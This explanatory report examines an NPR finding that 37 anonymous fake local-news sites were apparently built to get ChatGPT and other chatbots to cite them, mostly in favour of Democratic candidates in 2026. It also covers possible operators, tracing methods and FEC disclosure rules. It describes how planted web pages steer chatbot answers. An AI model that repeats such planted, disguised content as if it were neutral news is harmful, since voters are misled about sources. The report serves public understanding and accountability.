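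Gemini does not seem much harder to manipulate in general. Guerra and colleagues found no large difference between ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in how often the pages they planted succeeded. This makes it more likely that Google had done something specific about these sites or about elections. There is some evidence that Google treats elections differently. Gemini refused seven of NPR's questions, and States United found that from about February 2, 2026, Google's AI had begun giving lists of links instead of written summaries, apparently more often for election questions. If Google showed no summary for some of NPR's questions, AI Overview could not have cited the network there.

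A clean result on these 37 sites is also only a limited success. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Across the four chatbots, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told NPR that ChatGPT links to a variety of sources to let people "make their own judgements". OpenAI also acts to improve its models' answers when people report problems, according to Evans. Citing a range of sources does not help people judge a site like the Beacon, which hid what it was. ChatGPT could also have directed voters to official sources, but States United found that it mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of its answers.

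NPR ran its five repeat queries after receiving this reply, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon each time, so whatever OpenAI had done by then had not stopped the citations. The change might have needed more time to take effect. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI answers questions from stored copies of web pages, which can be out of date by half an hour or by more than a day. But OpenAI could still exclude a site from its search results while holding a stored copy of it. NPR reported that it was unclear what the company had changed, and Bot Mutiny's summary dates from October 31, so it would not include any later action.

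### Citations and votes

NPR counted links, and its count is probably a good guide to how often ChatGPT's answers used the network's material. An answer can link to a page without using it, but when Guerra and colleagues tested chatbots with a page they had planted, about 95% of the answers that linked to the page also used its content. Very few answers used the content without linking to it.

It is a much weaker guide to what voters came to believe. In NPR's five repeat queries, ChatGPT always linked to the Beacon but only sometimes described McCann as having the most detailed affordability plan. Two voters could have seen the same link next to quite different statements about him. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, most voters would not have opened the link, and almost all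 of the network's influence, if any, came through ChatGPT's wording.

NPR did not measure how many voters received such answers, and polls are a poor substitute. In a February 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39% of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections, a much larger share than Pew found doing so in October. Neither survey covered which candidates people had looked up or which sources they had seen. OpenAI could presumably use its own records to count the answers that linked to the 37 sites, but that count would not show whether anyone changed their vote. A voter who asks which candidates care about affordability may already have a favorite, and may read several other sources before Election Day.

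## Who runs and pays for the websites?

Nobody had publicly identified the operator when NPR published its article on October 30, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR could neither find nor reach whoever ran the sites, and Bot Mutiny's summary names no funder. NPR also contacted several candidates and groups that stood to benefit, with these results:

| Whom NPR contacted | Response |
|---|---|
| JoAnna Mendoza, a Democrat from Arizona whom the network promoted | Said that she was not behind the websites and did not know who was |
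| Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the official campaign organization of House Democrats | Denied involvement in a phone call |
| Sean McCann, the subject of the Kalamazoo Beacon's articles | Did not respond |
| American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic super PAC | Did not respond |
| Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC | Did not respond |
| House Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC | Did not respond |

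The available coverage does not contradict either denial. Mendoza also said she did not know who was responsible, whereas Bot Mutiny reports only that the DCCC denied involvement. It is unclear whether anyone at the DCCC suspected a particular operator, or whether its denial included the many consultants it hires.

A candidate could easily be unaware of such a network. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but they are not allowed to coordinate their advertising with candidates. If one had paid for the sites, Mendoza would ordinarily have found out when the public did. A volunteer working alone would also have had no need to tell her.

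The four who did not respond to NPR may have had nothing to do with the sites. NPR ran its tests on October 22 and 23, so its requests probably arrived in the last two weeks of the campaign, when press offices are busy. An uninvolved group also has little to gain from appearing in a story about fake newspapers. Even if one of the four had paid for the network, the other three would have had another reason for not replying, which could apply to all four.

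Bot Mutiny names only two promoted candidates whom NPR asked for comment, Mendoza and McCann, and only Mendoza replied. It is unclear whether NPR contacted the others. The websites' operator may also be someone NPR had no reason to contact.

### After NPR's article

NPR found that the sites mostly promoted Democrats, but not that Democrats had built or paid for them. Some commentators still wrote as if Democrats were responsible. *NPR Reveals Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs Into Deceiving Voters* (Strom, 2026), a post on the conservative site Hot Air, blames Democrats in its headline, and the page's description calls the network "Democrat-backed". Smith's headline on Legal Insurrection, about sites "boosting Democrats", was closer to the evidence.

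No coverage found since October 30 names a vendor or reports that the sites have closed or that anyone has claimed responsibility or filed a formal complaint. But that coverage is limited. Bot Mutiny and Strom both published on October 31, and attention soon turned to the election. Someone may have identified the operator since then.

### Who could have built the network?

The known facts fit at least four kinds of operator: a political group allied with the Democrats, a consultancy, an individual supporter, or someone who wanted to embarrass the party. The evidence does not favor any of them, but each would have left different traces.

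#### An allied political group

A group allied with the campaigns would have had an obvious motive to back the sites. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to optimize their messages for chatbots, but she considered it deceptive to pose as a news outlet.

Democrats have also received advice on how to influence chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found Democratic arguments "fragmented" in those answers. The chatbots cited news coverage most often, but the individual pages they relied on most were explainers, some from news outlets and some from parties and campaigns. The study's recommendation was for campaigns to make their candidates' positions on specific issues clearer online. A set of articles explaining McCann's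 policies fits that advice well, but the advice concerned candidates' own online presence, and anyone could have had the same idea without reading the study.

The list of promoted candidates might help identify a group behind the websites. Many political organizations publish endorsements, and almost any Democratic group's list would include candidates in close House races. Far fewer groups endorse candidates for Michigan city councils or judgeships. If one group had endorsed the same council and judicial candidates as the network, and few others, investigators would have good reason to examine it. A payment from that group to whoever bought the web addresses would be much stronger evidence.

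#### A consultancy

Political consultants were already persuading campaigns that chatbots were important. In August, WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns were starting to rewrite their websites with chatbots in mind. They were adding FAQ-style material and giving much more detail on policy positions that had once been "brief blurbs." WTOP also reported that chatbots seldom use paywalled articles and are more likely to refer to local news than to national news.

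A consultant who followed all of this advice might well produce free sites that resemble local news and are full of detailed policy articles written as questions and answers, which roughly describes the network. But the advice was public, so a volunteer could have followed it too.

Payments would be more informative. If the campaigns of several promoted candidates, or groups supporting them, had all paid the same small firm, that firm would be an obvious suspect. Payments to one of the large companies that work for Democrats everywhere would be weaker evidence. Investigators could also compare the 37 sites with websites that a firm openly lists as its work, since designers often reuse their own templates.

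A firm might have built the network without a client, to show future customers what it could do. If so, the candidates could truthfully deny knowing about the sites, and no campaign would have a payment to report. The best evidence for this explanation would be a sales presentation that used the Beacon as an example.

#### An individual supporter

One person, rather than an organization, could have paid for all 37 websites. A web address typically costs $10 to $15 for the first year, or around $500 for 37, and a single inexpensive hosting account can serve many small sites. If a chatbot wrote the articles, the whole project could have cost less than $1,000, not counting the operator's time.

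Other people have built large political websites with very little help. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, a Washington Post story (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), described the Ballot Brief, a voter guide created by a technology veteran named Ben Torres Ezrick. Ezrick used teams of AI agents to compile information from the web on thousands of candidates, and he wanted chatbots to use the result. When the Post tested chatbots with election questions, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. According to Ezrick's own data, Microsoft's AI systems referenced the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days. ChatGPT also relied frequently on two other new sites, and the founders of all three said they were tiny operations that depended almost entirely on AI.

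Anthropic's Claude at first linked mostly to established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it was also frequently linking to the Ballot Brief. Werdmuller (2026) quotes this finding in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* and argues that everyone should be disturbed that one person could have such success. The Ballot Brief helps show how much one person can do with AI, but because Ezrick runs it under his own name, it doesn't help explain why someone would run such a site anonymously.

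Anonymous sites can also be one person's work. Kennedy (2026), in *How an ex-Florida man is flooding Mass. political news*, attributed Mass Daily News, an anonymous right-wing site that covers politics across Massachusetts, to a single man. The site had published a story the day before Kennedy's post, whereas the Beacon had only 16 stories in total.

A personal payment card or email account linked to the 37 sites would suggest that an individual ran and paid for them, especially if that person had made similar sites before. Investigators would still need to check whether someone had reimbursed that person, because an employee or contractor might also use a personal account.

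#### Someone who wanted to embarrass Democrats

An opponent of the Democrats could have built the sites, hoping that journalists would find them and blame the party. Strom's headline is the kind of coverage that person would have wanted, but conservative commentators would probably have written the same thing whoever built the sites.

Someone bought 36 addresses within eight minutes, which made the websites easy to link to one another. The operator may have hoped the network would be discovered, been careless, or seen no reason to hide the connection.

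A plan like this depends on somebody noticing the sites, so it matters how VisionHeight found the first one. If an anonymous tip led the firm to the network and investigators traced it to the operator, that would be strong evidence of a setup. Accounts belonging to a Republican consultant would also support this explanation, as would articles that quietly damaged the candidates, for instance by giving them unpopular positions they did not hold. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions none of this.

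The plan would also have had a drawback for the opponent. ChatGPT ranked McCann first on affordability, so until someone exposed the sites, they may have been helping the candidates they were supposed to harm.

Bot Mutiny does not report that VisionHeight or Sjöstedt saw signs of a foreign government behind the websites, though one that wanted Americans to distrust their elections might have acted in much the same way.

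### How investigators traced earlier networks

Journalists and researchers have traced several earlier networks, on both the left and the right. They could often follow a name left by a company, writer or political committee, but NPR didn't have one.

#### Names on the sites

The Democratic-aligned network that Axios covered before the 2022 midterms was fairly easy to trace. Its sites had names like the Mile High Sentinel and the Southern Colorado Times. According to Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022), every site's "About Us" page named the company that ran it, Local Report Inc., which was set up in Florida the year before. The sites' mastheads also mentioned the American Independent, a progressive news organization in Washington. Axios compared bylines and found that six of the American Independent's writers had each contributed to most or all of the sites.

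The bylines supported what the mastheads suggested. Anyone can put another organization's name on a website, but it is harder to explain why the same six employees would write for dozens of supposedly local outlets. Bot Mutiny does not mention whether the articles on the 37 sites had bylines. If they did, investigators could check whether the writers existed and where else they had worked.

The 2022 sites were also more elaborate than the Beacon. They mixed slanted political stories with local news collected from elsewhere and short pieces about sports teams and attractions. Democratic campaigns cited the sites in advertisements, as Axios reported in its story on Colorado, so that partisan attacks appeared to come from a newspaper. This worked only if readers found the sites believable. The Beacon's operator could leave out the sports coverage if the site was meant mainly to supply chatbots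 with text on topics such as affordability.

NewsGuard also investigated sites linked to the American Independent in 2022, and the New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* summarized its report. The sites looked like standard local news outlets, but political stories praising President Biden and other Democrats and attacking Republicans dominated their coverage. NPR and VisionHeight established the political leaning of the 37 sites with this kind of review, but it did not lead them to the operator.

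The American Independent was still active in Michigan in 2026. *Soros-Funded Fake News Site Falsely Identified Abdul El-Sayed as 'Veteran'* (Anderson and Goodman, 2026), an August article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that the organization's Michigan Independent had mailed voters a publication resembling a local newspaper. It included a coffee cake recipe alongside articles supporting Democrats, and one headline wrongly described the party's Senate nominee as a veteran. Anderson and Goodman identify the Democratic operative David Brock as the American Independent's founder.

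Brock also founded American Bridge, one of the super PACs that did not respond to NPR. His role may be partly why NPR contacted it, but nothing connects either organization to the 37 sites. Unlike the Beacon's anonymous operator, the Michigan Independent put its name on its mailings. The overlap in location is also weak evidence of a link, because any group trying to win House seats in 2026 would have been interested in Michigan.

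Knowing which company owns a site does not always reveal who runs or pays for it. Columbia Journalism Review examined the Morning Mirror, which posed as a local news aggregator and listed Star Spangled Media LLC as its owner. A limited liability company (LLC) is cheap to set up, and some states' public records omit its owners' names. The Morning Mirror had no masthead or bylines, often repeated text from candidates' own websites, and seemed to have almost no audience. With so few readers, it would once have been nearly harmless, but a similar site could now matter more if chatbots cited it.

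#### Shared servers and tracking codes

The best-documented example is Metric Media, a conservative network of nearly 1,300 sites. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism has studied it since 2019 and publishes its findings in Columbia Journalism Review. Before the 2022 midterms, its researchers examined several websites attacking J.B. Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois. They connected People Who Play by the Rules PAC to the network because the PAC had paid for these sites, which shared a server with other Metric Media sites and resembled them in other ways.

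The researchers used public records and three commercial tools: RiskIQ, Farsight DNSDB and BuiltWith. DNSDB stores past records of which server each web address pointed to. An investigator can search it for other sites that have used the same server as a given site, including any that have since moved. RiskIQ offered similar historical data and other technical records.

BuiltWith catalogs the software that websites use, including the code that counts visitors. To use a service like Google Analytics, a site's operator adds code containing an account number to each page. If two sites share a number, the same person or company probably manages both, although people sometimes copy a page and forget to remove the original owner's code.

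These tools are most useful when an investigator already knows who owns one of the sites. The Tow Center could start with Metric Media, a publicly named company, and look for sites connected to it. An investigator who starts with 37 anonymous sites may find only more anonymous sites. But one link to a known person or company could be enough to suggest who runs them, such as a tracking code that also appeared on a consultant's own website. Bot Mutiny does not mention whether VisionHeight, Sjöstedt or NPR looked for shared tracking codes.

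Reporters sometimes identify who is behind such websites even without an obvious name to start from. *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (Payne, 2026), published in September, describes how The Florida Trib and the podcast *Question Everything* did so for a supposed local outlet in South Florida. Its introduction presents the case as a rare success among "digital mysteries that disappear down a rabbit hole".

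#### Payments and donors

The Tow Center used financial records to identify some of the people funding the network, in addition to its owners. A later report in Columbia Journalism Review, which included nonprofits and covered 2021 and 2022, raised the known funding from at least $1.6 million to $14 million. The researchers traced payments back to organizations tied to three wealthy conservatives: the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein, the technology investor Peter Thiel and the oil and gas billionaire Tim Dunn.

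The two totals differ partly because they cover different scopes and partly because some records appear slowly. Political committees report their spending during a campaign, but nonprofits file annual tax returns that often become public long after the election, so someone investigating Metric Media in October 2022 could have found records of only part of the money.

The Tow Center also knew which companies to search for. Committees and nonprofits name many of the businesses they pay, so a researcher can search thousands of filings for a known company. Nobody had a company name to search for in the case of the 37 sites when NPR published its story. The amounts involved may also make the payments harder to trace. Spending $14 million leaves many records, but a committee could pay for a $1,000 network as a small part of a consultant's monthly fee.

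Identifying the organization behind a website does not necessarily reveal the organization's donors. For example, investigators knew that One Nation, a nonprofit aligned with Senate Republicans, had its own news-style sites in 2026, but the group's donors remained hidden.

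## Did the operator have to disclose who paid, and what could still reveal it?

Whether the operator broke federal law by staying anonymous depends on who the operator was. A candidate or political committee would have had to put its name on every site. An outside group that spent very little probably would not have had to, and an unpaid individual had no duty to disclose anything. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, has regulated political websites this lightly since 2006.

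### When a website needs a "paid for by" notice

The FEC wrote the basic rules after a court rejected its earlier decision to exempt the internet almost entirely. It chose to cover only advertising that someone pays to place on another person's website. The FEC explained in *Internet communications* (Federal Register, 2006) that the "vast majority" of online communications would remain free from campaign finance regulation.

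The current federal regulation, *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, requires political committees, which include candidates' campaigns, parties and PACs, to put a notice on all their public websites, whatever the content. Anyone else needs one only on a "public communication" that urges people to vote for or against a candidate, or that asks for contributions. Online, a "public communication" is material that someone has paid to place or promote on another person's website, app or advertising platform, so a private group's own website does not qualify.

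Promotion falls under the disclosure rule only if the payment goes to the website or platform that gives the material more prominence. A group that bought Facebook ads urging people to vote for Sean McCann would have had to name itself in them. It would not have had to name itself if it got ChatGPT to cite its website without paying OpenAI, even if it had paid a consultant to make chatbots more likely to cite the site.

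### Three possible operators

#### A candidate or political committee

If a campaign or political committee ran the Kalamazoo Beacon, it had to post a notice on the site saying who paid for it. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives sample wording for a campaign, "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." A super PAC would have to give its name and contact details and state that no candidate had authorized the site. The regulation applies to all of a committee's public websites, including unofficial ones like the Beacon, although an FEC tip for treasurers, *Official committee website disclaimers* (2025), refers to a committee's "official" website.

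The committee would also have had to include the cost in its regular FEC reports, though perhaps only as part of a larger payment to a consultant.

The sites evidently carried no notice saying who paid for them, or NPR would have had a name to pursue. This is slight evidence that a political committee didn't run them, because a committee would have been breaking a clear rule, but the FEC had too few commissioners to punish anyone in 2026.

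On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with candidates. A party committee could therefore have paid for the sites with a candidate's full cooperation. The ruling concerned spending limits, so parties presumably still have to identify themselves as the payer.

#### An outside group

Even if it has never registered, a group generally counts as a political committee under federal law when it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections and its major purpose is electing candidates. It would then have to register and post a notice of who paid for its websites. A smaller group, or a nonprofit that mainly does something else, could leave that notice off its own websites.

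The operator might still have had to report its spending. The FEC defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat, without coordination with a candidate or party. The regulation *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* requires a person or group other than a political committee to file a report after spending more than $250 on such messages in one election. The report names the filer, the candidate and whoever received the money. The filer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it worked with the campaign.

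According to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*, spending of $10,000 or more must be reported within 48 hours. In the last weeks before an election, which in 2026 began on October 15, spending of $1,000 or more must be reported within 24 hours.

The opinion sites would probably count as express advocacy because they urged people to vote for a candidate. The Beacon probably would not, because it described McCann's positions and record. The FEC adds up spending separately for each election and office. If all 37 sites together cost less than $1,000, as they may have, the two sites for each House candidate cost about $54 at most. A group that ran the network at that price owed no report, but it would have owed one if it had paid a freelancer $300 to write for one of the opinion sites.

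A vendor's client could have been required to include a notice even if the vendor was not. If the vendor owned a site and sold space on it, a client who bought an article there urging people to vote for someone was paying to place it on another person's website, so the article had to name the client. If the vendor had only built the site for the client, the site was the client's own, and the article needed no notice unless the client was a political committee. Which rule applied might depend on whose name was on the account with the domain registrar.

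#### An individual

Someone who built the sites without pay did not have to post a notice or file a report. The FEC's guide *Internet communications and activity* (2006) explains that unpaid people may create, maintain or host a website to influence a federal election without registering or reporting. The exemption also covers groups of unpaid people, who can spend more than $1,000 on such activity without becoming a political committee. It applies even if the campaign knows about the work and agrees to it, so a volunteer could have discussed the Beacon with a candidate without having to disclose anything.

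The exemption does not cover people paid for the work, such as consultants, or advertisements bought on someone else's website. The text of the rule on Chan Robles' *Uncompensated Internet activity by individuals that is not an expenditure* does cover the use of "equipment or services", which would probably include a chatbot subscription.

The exemption has not changed since 2006, when one volunteer could hardly have filled 37 websites with articles in a few weeks. With a chatbot, one person can now do that quite easily.

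### Could the Beacon count as a news organization?

Federal law does not count the money a news organization spends on covering a campaign as political spending. If the Beacon qualified for this press exemption, an outside group would not have to report what it spent on the site or count it toward the $1,000 threshold for becoming a political committee.

If a candidate, party or political committee owned the Beacon, the exemption would not apply. The regulation *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media* requires outlets with such owners to give all opposing candidates reasonably equal coverage, and all 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann.

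An independent owner would have a better case for the press exemption. The FEC considers whether an outlet is a "press entity", meaning that it regularly produces news, commentary or editorials, and whether the material in question is part of its normal press work. The outlet does not have to be fair. In *AO 2005-16*, the FEC found that the exemption covered Fired Up, a company with openly progressive websites for individual states. Fired Up had no paid employees, and a Democratic activist wrote most of the content. The FEC noted that an outlet can keep the exemption even if it tells people how to vote.

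The FEC also looked favorably on Melothé, a planned internet television station that expected to feature and support only Democratic candidates. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) cites both decisions in the case of Courier, the left-leaning network that Tara McGowan founded. The complaint accused Courier of running outlets that "pose as local newspapers and use nondescript names", which would also fairly describe the Beacon. The commissioners voted 6 to 0 to dismiss the complaint, according to Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022).

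But Courier had hired experienced journalists and covered nonpolitical subjects, even right before the 2020 election, and the FEC relied on both facts. The Beacon covered only McCann, and nobody has identified any journalist who worked there.

The 1986 Supreme Court case *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* is also unfavorable to the Beacon. An anti-abortion group that published a regular newsletter put out a "Special Edition" before the 1978 Massachusetts primaries. According to FindLaw's summary, the edition listed about 400 candidates but printed photographs of only 13, all of whom supported the group's views. People who had never worked on the newsletter prepared the edition, and it went to a much larger audience than the newsletter did. The court ruled that the edition was not comparable to the newsletter and could not share any exemption the newsletter had, according to Justia.

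Like the Special Edition, the Beacon appeared shortly before an election to promote a candidate. Its owner could argue that the Beacon had no regular edition for comparison and that articles about McCann were its normal product. That argument seems weak for a site that was seven weeks old on Election Day. Still, none of these decisions involved an outlet devoted to one politician, and the FEC has tended to side with publishers. Brendan Fischer, a campaign finance lawyer, called the exemption "the third rail of campaign finance" in the Campaign Legal Center's *Newsroom or PAC?*, because neither party wants to decide who counts as the media.

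One commissioner in the Courier case, Sean Cooksey, wanted to drop the "press entity" requirement and judge only whether the content served a press function. That would have made it easier for sites like the Beacon to qualify for the exemption. Under either approach, though, the owner would normally have to come forward to claim it.

### State and local races

The FEC's rules cover only federal elections, so the Wolverine State Report's articles about city council candidates fall under Michigan law. The Beacon falls under the federal rules instead, and the FEC says a message that concerns only federal candidates does not have to follow state laws on notices.

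Michigan's Campaign Finance Act has long required posters, pamphlets and other printed matter about candidates to carry the name of whoever paid for them, with an exception for individuals acting on their own. It has also required reports of independent spending above about $100 a year, a lower threshold than the federal one. It is unclear whether the rule on printed matter reaches a website like the Wolverine State Report. The network also promoted candidates in other states, where other rules apply.

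### Records that could name the operator or funder

A political committee that paid for the sites should appear in its own spending reports. For committees that file quarterly, the remaining deadlines are in the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* (2026). Together with the regular October report, they give this schedule:

| Payments made in 2026 | Report due |
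|---|---|
| July 1 to September 30 | October 15, 2026 |
| October 1 to 14 | October 22, 2026 |
| October 15 to November 23 | December 3, 2026 |
| November 24 to December 31 | January 31, 2027 |

Someone bought 36 of the web addresses on September 15. A committee that paid for them directly should have reported the payment by mid-October, two weeks before NPR's article. The December 3 reports are more likely to show payments to writers, or to a consultant who sent a bill after the election. Those reports should already be public, since the FEC has kept publishing them despite its shortage of commissioners. No available coverage describes anyone searching them for payments connected to the network.

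Outside groups and individuals also report quarterly if they exceed the $250 threshold. Their October spending may not become public until the end of January unless it was large enough to require a faster report.

Nonprofits' tax returns take longer. In the Courier case, the FEC found the outlet listed as a subsidiary in the tax return of Acronym, the nonprofit that owned it. The return covered a financial year that ended in April 2019 but was dated March 2020. A nonprofit that paid for the network in the fall of 2026 might not file until late 2027. The return would probably help only if the nonprofit owned the company that ran the sites, because nonprofits do not have to list every small payment to a contractor. The public version also usually leaves out donors' names.

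#### Registrar and hosting records

The registrar's customer file is the most direct way to identify who bought the web addresses. Prosecutors can demand such records in a criminal investigation, and a party to a lawsuit can ask a court for them. American courts often require a plaintiff to show that the case has some merit before unmasking an anonymous speaker. A rival candidate who was only annoyed by the Beacon would struggle to show that, but a real newspaper whose name one of the sites had copied might succeed.

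Investigators may not have much time to obtain payment records. ICANN, which coordinates the web address system, generally requires registrars to keep payment information for at least 180 days after a purchase. For these addresses, that period ends in mid-March 2027. Some registrars keep records for much longer, and the same card may have been charged again for hosting. But a card in the operator's name would not necessarily lead to the funder.

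#### A complaint to the FEC

Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC, even without knowing who ran the sites. The commission keeps complaints confidential until it closes a case, so someone may already have filed one without announcing it.

A complaint to the FEC probably wouldn't produce an answer soon, because the agency needs four commissioners to approve an investigation and had only two in the fall of 2026. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that two members of Congress had asked the FEC in July for help with AI chatbots. In *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, Greenwood (2026) expected the Senate to confirm two more commissioners on December 7, which would bring the FEC to four.

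They would inherit more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for civil penalties. The Courier complaint took 18 months, although the commission had all six members for most of that time. A new complaint about 37 cheap websites would probably take longer, and the registrar might have deleted the payment details by then.

### Was it wrong to hide who paid?

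Renée DiResta, one of the specialists NPR interviewed, objected to the fake news outlets but not to writing for chatbots. She told NPR that disclosing the funding "would be obviously the ethical thing to do here", according to Bot Mutiny. Failing that, she thought the operator should at least have indicated that the sites were linked.

Her second suggestion would require much less than the first. A line on the Beacon saying that its operator ran 36 other political websites would have warned readers in Kalamazoo without naming anyone. The FEC's rules on notices do not require such a line, even from a political committee.

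Warren stressed that disguised advertising is old, saying "There's nothing new under the sun." Nothing in Bot Mutiny's account suggests that he was defending the practice, so he and DiResta may not disagree about whether it was wrong. His point matters more for the remedy, since an old problem suggests the old solution of a notice on the page. That may not be enough here, because someone who reads only ChatGPT's answer will not see a notice on the Beacon unless ChatGPT repeats it.

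There is also a case for letting people campaign anonymously, since some risk losing a job or being harassed for their views. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But readers of an unsigned leaflet know that the author is hiding, whereas the Beacon gave its readers a false idea of who was writing. The case for anonymity is therefore stronger for the network's openly partisan sites, whose readers could see which side the sites supported even without knowing who had paid.
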